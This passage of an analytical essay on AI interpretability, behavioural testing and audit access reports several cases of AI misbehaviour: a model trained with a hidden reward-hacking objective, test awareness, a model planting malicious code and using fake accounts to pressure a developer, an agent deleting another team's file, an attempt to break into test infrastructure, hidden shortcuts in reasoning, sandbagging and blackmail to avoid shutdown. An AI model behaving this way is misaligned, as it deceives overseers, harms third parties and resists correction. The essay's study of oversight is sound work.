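The researchers selected all these examples from their successes. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they saw only a small part of the mechanism. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that people needed a few hours to understand a graph, even for prompts of only tens of words. The replacement model is a rough copy of the original. When the features fully replaced the corresponding parts of an 18-layer model, the copy's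 most likely next token matched the original's on only about half the prompts. The researchers close the gap by adding corrections for each prompt, but nobody can interpret these corrections. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, so the graph can't show why the model attended to the user's suggestion.

### A model with a hidden objective

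In the arithmetic and poetry examples, the researchers chose what to examine. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) set a harder problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train language models using a *reward model*, a second network that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents describing supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases that it had read about but had not been trained to exploit.

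Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could examine its parameters and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. The successful teams used autoencoders, but they also questioned the model cleverly and searched the training data. Because they had the training data as well as the parameters, the game is better evidence for the value of access than for that of interpretability. These teams also knew that there might be something to find.

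Lindsey and colleagues traced how the objective worked. One feature, which represented the reward models' biases, was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, whatever the subject. The same sentences activated it only once when they were not formatted as a conversation. The model tended to add a rhyme about its own poem, and suppressing the bias features cut the probability of this from about 48% to 12%. After a question about law schools, it told users to call the emergency services in 42% of samples and to vote in 56%. With the features suppressed, these fell to 6% and 0%. The bias features also made the model more likely to recommend chocolate for soup, but several other pathways had a stronger effect, apparently because training had also created a direct habit. An auditor who found only the bias features would have had a true but incomplete explanation.

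Lindsey and colleagues knew the objective in advance. *Activation Oracles* (2025) came closer to automatic detection by training a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. In three tests on models that conceal information, this approach beat every earlier tool that looks inside a model. In two of the tests, it also matched or beat the best methods that don't look inside the model. Those methods were sometimes as simple as having the model complete a sentence that began "The secret is...".

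Results in 2026 were less encouraging. In one study that Barez and colleagues review, automated investigators predicted a model's behaviour no better with such tools than with transcripts alone. In another, an explainer could pass the standard tests without access to the insides of the model it was explaining. A fluent description of a model's activations could therefore be guesswork based on the prompt.

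### Finding a mechanism without controlling it

Understanding a mechanism doesn't necessarily let anyone change one behaviour without affecting others. Suppose the lender wants to remove the income penalty from its network. The penalty comes from h2, so the lender deletes h2. But h2 also limits how much debt an applicant can have. An applicant with an income of 1.0 and a debt of 0.7, whom the network used to refuse, now scores 0.6 and gets the loan.

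In a large network, other components can also take over the work of a deleted one. Researchers can instead *steer* a model by adding a direction to its activations, for example to make it less likely to flatter the user. A direction that works on the examples used to find it often works less well on related tasks. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which prompt instructions and ordinary retraining often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. The sleeper agent is an extreme example of the gap between detecting a behaviour and removing it. Researchers could detect its hidden behaviour almost perfectly, but safety training did not remove it.

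One success is PISCES, a method that uses autoencoder features to find the parameters associated with a topic, such as biological toxins, and edits them. According to Barez and colleagues, the edits cut models' accuracy on the topic to near chance and preserved their general abilities. They also warn that some prompts may still recover part of the knowledge, without any sign that the edit has failed.

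### Whether inspection can certify an absence

A regulator might want to know that a model has no ability to deceive, or no hidden objective. Tests can reveal either but can't prove that it is absent, because the model might behave differently on an untested input. Barez and colleagues consider verifying that a model lacks a capability one of the main reasons for studying its mechanisms. Orgad and colleagues doubt that anyone could credibly call a model free of deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions.

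Algebra can prove absence in the loan network because it covers every case, and it shows that nobody with a debt above 0.375 can get a loan. Barez and colleagues see a need for such proofs but explain why current tools can't provide them for large models. If a team examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, there could still be one in the other 70%. If the team studied a replacement model, the original could contain a circuit that the copy lacks, as Wiener's point about imitating a black box implies.

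Explanations that look complete can also turn out to be wrong. In 2023, researchers published an explanation of how small networks had learned a type of algebra called group operations. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third team found gaps in both. The networks were tiny compared with a commercial language model, and the researchers were trying to understand them fully.

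The sceptics are therefore right about the models now in use. Interpretability is much better at showing that something is present in a network than at showing that it is absent, because one convincing mechanism can establish presence, while certifying absence requires accounting for the whole network. Barez and colleagues suggest that teams report how much they examined, for example by writing that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores. Such a report is honest, but it doesn't certify that the network has no deception circuit.

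Building models that people can inspect may be easier than deciphering existing ones. Leo Gao and colleagues trained language models in which most parameters are exactly zero. In the sparsest, with fewer than 1% of parameters nonzero, the circuits for particular tasks were small, and tests confirmed that they were necessary and sufficient for those tasks. However, such models perform worse and are much more expensive to train. As of late 2026, researchers still had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and GPT-3 had thousands of times as many in 2020. For ordinary models, building the features for circuit tracing can take thousands of hours of processor time even at 9 billion parameters. Researchers also have no agreed standard for judging whether the resulting explanation is correct.

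### What a refused applicant would get from this

Patching could show the refused applicant that h2 accounted for 1.2 of the 1.4 points separating them from a typical successful applicant, but somebody would still have to explain what h2 measures. A counterfactual about debt would be more useful, and finding one doesn't require looking inside the network. None of these tools could reveal a wrong figure in the lender's file. Orgad and colleagues similarly note that developers can use a mechanism to redesign a model, but a doctor needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features.

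Inspection could help applicants indirectly by showing whether a network's decisions depend on a trait that isn't among its inputs. A network that never receives an applicant's sex may still infer it from other information, as Amazon's résumé screener in effect did. LIME and SHAP can't score the influence of sex in such cases because it isn't an input. An investigator could train a probe to find a direction in the network's activations that represents sex, remove that direction, and count how many decisions change. If many refusals of women became approvals, the investigator would have good reason to suspect discrimination, but would have to check that the removal hadn't also erased something legitimate, such as length of employment. The test requires access to the network's activations and a set of applicants whose sex is known, and a bank that rents its model from a vendor may have neither.

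## What testing from the outside can reveal

An investigator who cannot obtain a network's activations can usually still run it. *Behavioural evaluation* means testing a model by giving it inputs and judging its outputs, without examining its insides. This is Ashby's method for the sealed box, except that a computer can run thousands of trials overnight. Testers don't need a theory of how the network works, so they can test the nine-parameter loan network and a commercial language model the same way.

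Tests are best at showing that a model can do something, because one success is enough. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, often before their release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems, in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology. Testers could still bypass every system's safeguards in some way, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Safeguards did improve between model generations, as the time testers took to find a general way past a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours.

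A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because the testers may have phrased the task badly or allowed too little time, or the model may have held back. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of the AISI report, notes that models could sometimes underperform strategically when testers told them to. AISI had no evidence at that time that models did so spontaneously.

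### Counting failures

Suppose a tester runs a model on n independent cases and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 0.1% per use. A model that failed at that rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show which. The tester would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one failure in a million uses. A few failures raise the bound only moderately. With three failures in 3,000 trials, the observed rate is 0.1% and the upper bound is about 0.26%.

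A shop could tolerate 1,000 bad product suggestions in a million, but a hospital could not accept fatal doses at the same rate. Somebody therefore has to decide how much harm is tolerable before choosing the number of trials.

Testers can also compare groups. Suppose a lender's network approves 300 of 1,000 women and 360 of 1,000 men, a gap of 6 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is

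√(0.30 · 0.70 / 1000 + 0.36 · 0.64 / 1000) ≈ 0.021

which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 10 points. The gap is therefore unlikely to be chance. With only 100 women and 100 men and the same approval rates, the interval would run from −7 to 19 points, and the tester could not conclude much.

The comparison shows that outcomes differ but not why, since the women in the sample may have had more debt. If the network receives sex as an input, the tester can resubmit each application with only that entry changed. Otherwise, the tester can compare women and men with similar finances. Both tests can be done without looking inside the network, but they require applicants' data, which may be harder for an outsider to get than the model.

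### When use differs from the test

The formula for the upper bound assumes that the trials are independent, but often they are not. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, began publishing comparisons of how often AI agents cheat in December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

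Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that wide, but the 0.8% is less precise than it would be if the runs were independent, because a model tends to behave similarly when it repeats a task. Suppose 3,000 clean trials consist of 600 cases run five times each, and the model always does the same thing in all five. The tester has only 600 independent observations, and the upper bound is 0.5% instead of 0.1%.

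A low cheating rate on small tasks may not carry over to larger ones either. The warning in Cawley's (2026) title, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, seems reasonable, but a model that behaves well on such tasks may still cheat when more is at stake.

Testers also miss failures. AISI used an automated monitor to count attempts at cheating and described the results as lower bounds because the monitor could miss some. If a monitor catches 80% of failures, 3,000 trials without an alarm give an upper bound of 0.125% on the failure rate. In one attempt, after AISI had accidentally made a hacking task impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test infrastructure. This set off a security alert but caused no damage. A tester can therefore discover a kind of failure nobody had thought to look for, but usually only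 if it is conspicuous.

Real cases may also differ from the test cases. If 1% of the 3,000 trials involve self-employed applicants, the tester has just 30 such trials. A clean record then gives a bound of 9.5% for the self-employed, even though the overall bound is 0.1%. If a third of the lender's actual customers are self-employed, the 0.1% bound does not apply to its customers as a whole.

Averages are even less useful when someone chooses the input on purpose. Suppose an employee adds a secret rule to the loan network, so that it approves anyone with an income of exactly 0.7312 on the network's scale. If incomes have four decimal places and are evenly spread, about one random applicant in 10,000 has that income. A tester who tries 3,000 random applicants has a 74% chance of never entering it, but the employee's friends can enter it every time.

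### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the loan network, a language model can sometimes tell a tester from a customer. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it may be being tested, which can change how it behaves. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developer intends. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also finds its newer models can often recognize tests. It adds that unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal a test.

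The 96% figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it changed its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's audits, which come closer to measuring the effect. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. This is a good objection, because without that estimate nobody knows how far to discount the model's good results.

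The discount could be large. Suppose a model has a clean record over 3,000 trials, suspects a test in 96% of them, and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 120 trials show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. They put an upper bound of about 2.5% on its failure rate in that condition, or 25,000 failures in a million unsuspecting uses. This figure is pessimistic for ordinary use if the model sometimes suspects a test there too. If it did so in 96% of uses and behaved well in all of them, the overall bound would return to 0.1%. Awareness distorts the result only when the model's suspicions differ between test and use.

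Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people unconnected to the test. It used fake accounts to press a developer to approve the code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

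Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This seems right, since the model's reasoning included the same justification when the people were real.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. More good results on the same kind of test won't show which explanation is right, because either cause would produce them. Researchers could run the same task with and without signs that it is a test. If they have access to the activations, they could also suppress whatever represents the model's suspicion that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

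### Reading the model's reasoning

Testers also read the reasoning that many language models write before answering, looking for plans to cheat or signs that the model suspects a test. This text is more informative than the answer alone, but it is still an output and may not show how the model reached its answer. For example, Claude's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one did not match how it had computed the sum. A written plan to cheat is good evidence that a model is cheating, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that it isn't.

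Training can weaken that evidence further. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone monitoring only the written reasoning. But the share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

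*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that gives further details. The run was small and produced no model that Google released. The 61% refers to the frequency of terms related to cheating, while solutions that looked like shortcuts became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would have increased from 11 to 46 and open ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80, a much smaller decline than that in the terms related to cheating.

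In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, though a single small run can't show how large the effect would be in another model. Google says it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and this result strongly supports that policy.

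Models may also need to write down less of their reasoning as they improve. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, describes a test of the hardest mathematics problems models could solve without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. A monitor that reads the reasoning could therefore miss a fairly complicated plan. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, but they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models omit things unprompted.

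AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May 2026, after interviewing 25 experts for a report introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI warned that oversight could degrade. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

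### Whether clean tests can support a claim of absence

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that governments increasingly expect evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, is not on the way to escaping human control, and has limited ability to cause a catastrophe. Most of the available evidence comes from behavioural tests. But a model that conceals an objective whenever someone tests it produces the same test results as a model with no such objective, so the results can't distinguish them. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as sufficient for measuring bias and for showing that a capability is present.

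Their argument is valid for a model that never slips up. For other models, Bayes' theorem gives the strength of the evidence:

odds after testing = odds before testing × P(clean record if it has a hidden objective) / P(clean record if it has none)

Suppose a tester initially puts the chance that a model has a hidden objective at 10%, and a model without one always produces a clean record. If a hidden objective would show in one trial out of 1,000, a model that has one has a 5% chance of producing a clean record over 3,000 trials. A clean record then lowers the tester's estimate to about 0.5%. If the objective shows at that rate only in the 120 trials where the model doesn't detect a test, the estimate falls only to 9%. If the objective never shows, the estimate stays at 10%.

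Behavioural tests can therefore support a claim that a model is not deceptive, but only if there is a separate reason to believe that the tests would expose a deceptive model. Providing such reasons is part of the purpose of a *safety case*, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Advocates point out that aviation and medical regulators already rely on such arguments. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft can meet, whereas advanced AI has no comparable limits.

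That reply doesn't address the best version of the safety-case argument, which is about what a model can do. *Scheming* means knowingly and deceptively pursuing an objective that conflicts with the developer's. The Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests whether a model can work out its own circumstances and use that information, and whether it can reason its way around oversight. A model would probably need both abilities to scheme, so one that fails these tests very likely can't scheme successfully in deployment, whatever its objectives are. The paper made this case for the latest Gemini models at the time.

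An inability argument doesn't require proof that the model has good intentions, but it can be wrong if the model fails tests on purpose. It also stops working once models become capable enough. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) relied on similar premises. Anthropic argued that its models were weak at deception on complex tasks, and it based its claim that they lacked consistent dangerous goals partly on their limited ability to reason subtly about evaluation. It acknowledged that it was not highly confident in how well its tests had drawn out the models' capabilities. Such premises would be hard to defend for Mythos 5.2, since the audits found that awareness of being tested shaped its choices in 43% of transcripts. The word "cannot" in Seth and Sankarapu's title is too strong for a claim about all models, but it is becoming more accurate for the most capable ones.

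### How much access auditors get

Seth and Sankarapu sort audits by the auditor's access, adapting a classification from Stephen Casper and colleagues' *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

| Level | What the auditor gets | For the loan network |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Scores for invented applicants |
| Outside-the-box | Documents as well, such as summaries of the training data | The lender's account of how it built the network |
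| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as activations or gradients, usually under a confidentiality agreement | h1 and h2 for each applicant |
| White-box | All the parameters, the training data and access to the training process | The nine parameters and the past applications |
| State-embedded | Privileged access under a government's legal powers | Whatever the law lets an inspector demand |

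The levels aren't strictly ordered, because documents describe a model without giving a deeper view of it, and legal powers concern who the auditor is. Still, the table helps match the level of access to the question. An auditor can measure a gap in approval rates with queries and suitable applicant data. Queries would probably miss the secret income of 0.7312, but it would be obvious to anyone who read the network's code. In a large language model, a similar trigger could stay hidden even from an auditor who had every parameter. More access doesn't guarantee an answer, but it makes more tests possible, including the probes and training-data searches that helped teams find a model's hidden objective.

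Outside evaluators mostly study models' behaviour. According to Seth and Sankarapu, AISI gets voluntary grey-box access to some models. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has behavioural access under confidentiality agreements. Apollo Research, which tests for deception, also gets supporting documents.

Seth and Sankarapu use the term *audit gap* for the difference between the access needed to produce the evidence a law accepts and the access independent evaluators normally have. Their inventory of 21 entries covers 17 laws, codes and guidelines from 13 jurisdictions, plus four entries for comparison, such as a vetoed Californian bill. They rate 16 entries amber because outsiders could check the relevant claims partially or with better access. Three are red because the necessary access isn't in general use: a group of articles in the EU's AI Act, California's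 SB-53 of 2025, and the vetoed bill. Singapore's testing scheme falls between green and amber because it is mostly limited to properties that tests can measure, such as bias and robustness. A United Nations resolution has no rating.

The inventory is weaker than the argument it supports. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four entries against the primary legal texts. Their discussion refers to four red entries, but the table has only three. The 17 supposedly recent instruments also include a strategy from the United Arab Emirates that their own references date to 2017.

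Seth and Sankarapu's red rating for SB-53 is more troubling. The law requires developers to report how they assessed catastrophic risks and to disclose critical incidents within 15 days. It accepts behavioural tests and documents as evidence, so by their definition the gap should be small. They rate it red because tests and documents can't verify the absence of hidden objectives, a claim they derive from what they call the law's implicit technical assumption. They concede that a developer can comply without closing the gap, and that many of these instruments are designed to require a careful process instead of proof about the model. The inventory therefore doesn't establish that governments demand proof that a model has no hidden objectives, though a regulator who did demand it would face the problem they describe.

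Under one proposal, developers would voluntarily let evaluators check internal evidence inside a secure computing environment. For each claim, the evaluator would reproduce a probe, an activation-patching result and a comparison of the model before and after safety training, then publish the outcome even if the checks failed. Its proponents think probes and some patching are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not the full set of checks for the largest models.

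The proposal is sensible as an experiment, but its standards are loose. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would pass, although the falsification probe in *AgentDecept* did better than that and still missed most cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. The proposal also covers only claims that an evaluator can check on test cases, such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons", which excludes "the model has no hidden objectives". Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if such pilots found internal evidence no better than well-designed behavioural tests at identifying misaligned models.

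Some important facts are about the developer's organisation, and no amount of access to the model would reveal them. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside the company and test its safety claims there. They could check, for example, whether monitors cover every place where the company uses its own agents and whether those monitors would detect an agent that had gone rogue. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Evaluators can learn much more this way than through queries from outside, but only if the developer lets them in.

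## Opacity by choice and remedies other than explanation

Much of what keeps outsiders from learning about AI systems is a choice, such as a developer's refusal to give evaluators access. Some critics object that the phrase "black box" hides such choices, because it covers both a firm that won't publish its error rates and a network whose billions of parameters are unreadable, which nobody can blame on the firm.

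### nH Predict

Cofone makes this case in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* with the example of nH Predict, a tool that the American insurer UnitedHealth used on elderly patients who needed nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the government's health cover for older people. The tool compares a new patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

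UnitedHealth described nH Predict as a "care-support tool", but STAT, a medical news outlet, reported in its series *Denied by AI* that the company set an overall target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the tool's projections, and that employees who strayed from the projections could lose their jobs. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) describes a patient for whom the tool projected 16.6 days. The patient's lawyer said the coverage denial came on day 17. If the target applied to the average stay, staff could have added about 17 days in total across 100 patients with that projection, roughly enough to double one patient's stay.

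Cofone argues that outsiders could have spotted trouble years earlier from figures UnitedHealth already had. Senate investigators found that its insurance arm initially denied 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. The public could see only its denial rate for all types of care, which rose from 7.3% to 7.6%. Publishing the rate for each type of care would have revealed the change without disclosing any code.

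The figures don't establish that nH Predict caused the increase. They count refusals to authorise care in the first place, and UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that the algorithm did not decide whether to admit patients to nursing facilities. The company was also introducing other kinds of automation at the time. Cofone's narrower point still holds, because he treats denial rates as a sign of where to investigate.

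He makes a similar argument about appeals. According to a 2023 lawsuit by patients' families, patients who appealed won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Those reversals are weak evidence about the other 99,800 cases, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. High reversal rates are also common in the industry. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, and that patients appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. So the popular claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate is unfounded, though the appeal figures were a good reason to check a random sample of denials.

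In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. A company able to try this knows a good deal about its own mistakes, even if it understands little about its algorithms.

In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, its design goals, the evaluation and pay of the staff who used it, and the work of the company's AI review board (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The order excluded the tool's data, rules and source code as irrelevant to the claim. UnitedHealth's policies promised that clinical staff and physicians would decide on insurance claims, so the families suing it can win by showing that the software decided, without showing how it calculated its results. The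 case has not reached trial, and the families were given until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

This case illustrates opacity by choice, but it is a poor example of a firm using the term "black box" as an excuse, because UnitedHealth mainly objected that the requests were irrelevant or too burdensome. The company also disputes that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Potter's description of the tool would also fit a fairly simple program.

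### Mystery as a sales technique

Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, accuses AI companies of cultivating mystery because it helps sell their products. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where an engineer planned to shut the model down and seemed to be cheating on his spouse. The model threatened blackmail in 84% of the runs, and news coverage described the inner workings of such models as a black box. Salvaggio replies that the testers gave the model only two options, blackmail or shutdown, and that it produced text to fit the story they had written.

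Salvaggio distinguishes interpretability from transparency. A company can publish the sources of its training data, the criteria it used to assess them, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it adds to each conversation) without understanding any of its model's neurons. According to Salvaggio, much of what set xAI's chatbot Grok apart when it launched as a "maximum truth-seeking AI" was a line of plain English in its system prompt. He recalls that earlier campaigners against black boxes asked what data went into banks' lending software, not about the mathematics of neural networks.

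In *Algorithmic Agnotology*, the sociologist Alondra Nelson (2026) makes the stronger accusation that AI companies exploit technical complexity to obscure who is accountable. The title borrows the historian Robert Proctor's term for the strategic production of ignorance. *When the "Black Box Problem" Becomes the Default Message*, a forum post about another version of Nelson's talk, lists information that companies withhold, such as unpublished research, the results of attempts to break their models, and internal monitoring logs. In Nelson's view, companies blur the difference between what nobody can know and what they already know or could find out.

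The companies do withhold such material, but not necessarily by pleading ignorance. In the best-documented disputes, SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet claimed trade secrets, and UnitedHealth argued about relevance. Nelson's accusation fits the public statements of AI developers better than the legal defences of the firms that use AI on people. Some secrecy is also reasonable, since a full account of how testers broke a model's safeguards would help others do the same.

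Cofone thinks firms' usual defences of secrecy deserve more scrutiny. One defence is that people who know the criteria will game them. They can do so only if they can easily change what the criteria measure without really improving their position, and Cofone thinks these conditions rarely hold together. A borrower who cuts their debt to qualify under the nine-parameter loan network hasn't gamed it, because they really do owe less. But a borrower who moves the debt into a relative's name for a month has, so a lender could fairly publish the role of debt and withhold how it detects such transfers.

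Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, turn this into a legal test. They treat the decision-maker as an agent that is supposed to serve the public but has interests of its own. They argue that if outcomes differ strongly between social groups, or errors fall mostly in one direction, the law should presume that the firm owes further disclosure unless it can show otherwise. A regulator would then not have to prove wrongdoing before seeing the evidence. The test depends on someone having already collected data on outcomes, which Medicare's regulator had not done for each type of care.

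### What developers really do not know

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Salvaggio quotes this and accepts that it is true of the connections inside a network. But he argues that we know how language models work in general, because they associate words, and whatever appears most often in the data appears most often in the output.

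No disclosure rule would have revealed how Claude added 36 and 59, because nobody knew. Claude said it carried the one, and the frequency of textbook explanations in its training data accounts for that statement, but nobody could have deduced its actual method from the data. Anthropic's researchers had to look for it, even though their own company had built the model and they could inspect it completely.

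Tran (2026) says in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that the opacity of large models is intrinsic to their mathematics. This claim goes further than the evidence, because researchers have traced the causes of some outputs.

Both sides are therefore right about different questions. A firm can count how many women it refused without understanding its network, so it can never cite complexity as a reason for not giving the number. But the network may be so complex that the firm really can't say how it inferred an applicant's sex. Cofone makes nearly the same distinction when he says that complexity limits explanation but doesn't prevent scrutiny.

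Some facts are missing simply because nobody recorded them. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, points out that companies often log the inputs and outputs of an AI service but not the model version, prompt or threshold that shaped the result. The supplier may have since replaced the model. A lender in this position can't reconstruct how it reached a past refusal, even if its network has only nine parameters. A record-keeping rule would help the applicant more than a better explanation method.

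### Rudin's case for simple models

A firm could use an *inherently interpretable model* instead of explaining a complicated one. Such a model, for example a short scoring table, is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that these models should be the default wherever a mistake can seriously harm someone.

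Rudin argued that if a post-hoc explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, a user can't trust it in any particular case, and so can't fully trust the model either. Rudin also called it a myth that a model has to be complicated to predict well, at least for data arranged in columns with clear meanings, such as age, income and number of previous loans. Very different models often fit such data about equally well, and when there are many good models, at least one is likely to be simple.

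Rudin's best-known example is a set of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else. On data from Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial tool whose workings are secret. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid had found in 2018 that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

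Anybody can see that Rudin's first rule treats young men differently from young women, and can object to it, which is a real advantage over COMPAS. But COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model, so the comparison shows only that secrecy brought no gain in accuracy, not what a court would lose by giving up a neural network.

Much of the more direct evidence on that supports Rudin. Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression for medical predictions. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, machine learning was no better on average. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) predicted deaths from pneumonia with a model that people can read as a set of graphs, mostly one for each variable. Its AUROC was 0.858, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Górski (2026), in *Against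 Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, cites research in which banks tended to prefer simple models that were accurate enough, and says this matches his own experience with the sector.

Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues (2022) compared methods on 45 tabular datasets and found that combinations of decision trees generally did better than neural networks. This undermines the case for using neural networks on such data, but it gives little support to Rudin's argument, because a person can't follow hundreds of trees at once either. The comparison is also out of date, since Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables, outperformed earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows.

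The most direct challenge to the demand for explainability comes from an economics paper, *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021). It models a regulator who oversees a firm with different incentives and can learn only a limited amount about the firm's algorithm. In this model, restricting the firm to fully transparent algorithms is inefficient if the best prediction is complicated and the two sides' interests don't differ too much. The regulator does better by permitting complex algorithms and auditing them for the specific harm it fears, such as a racial disparity. In an application to consumer lending, complex algorithms with targeted audits served both the lender and the regulator better than simple ones.

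Simple models for tabular data are thus often as accurate as complex ones, but sometimes they are slightly less accurate. A drop of one percentage point would mean 10,000 more wrong decisions among a million applicants, and those applicants would be worse off for the sake of clarity that mostly benefits others. Rudin's proposed rule accounts for this because it would forbid a black box only where an interpretable model performs as well. A milder version would make firms that sell black boxes report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. That seems hard to object to, although a firm that wants to sell the complicated model has little reason to try hard to make the simple one accurate.

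Having to write down the rule would also help in the loan network example, because the lender would probably ask why a higher income could count against an applicant and remove the penalty before refusing anyone.

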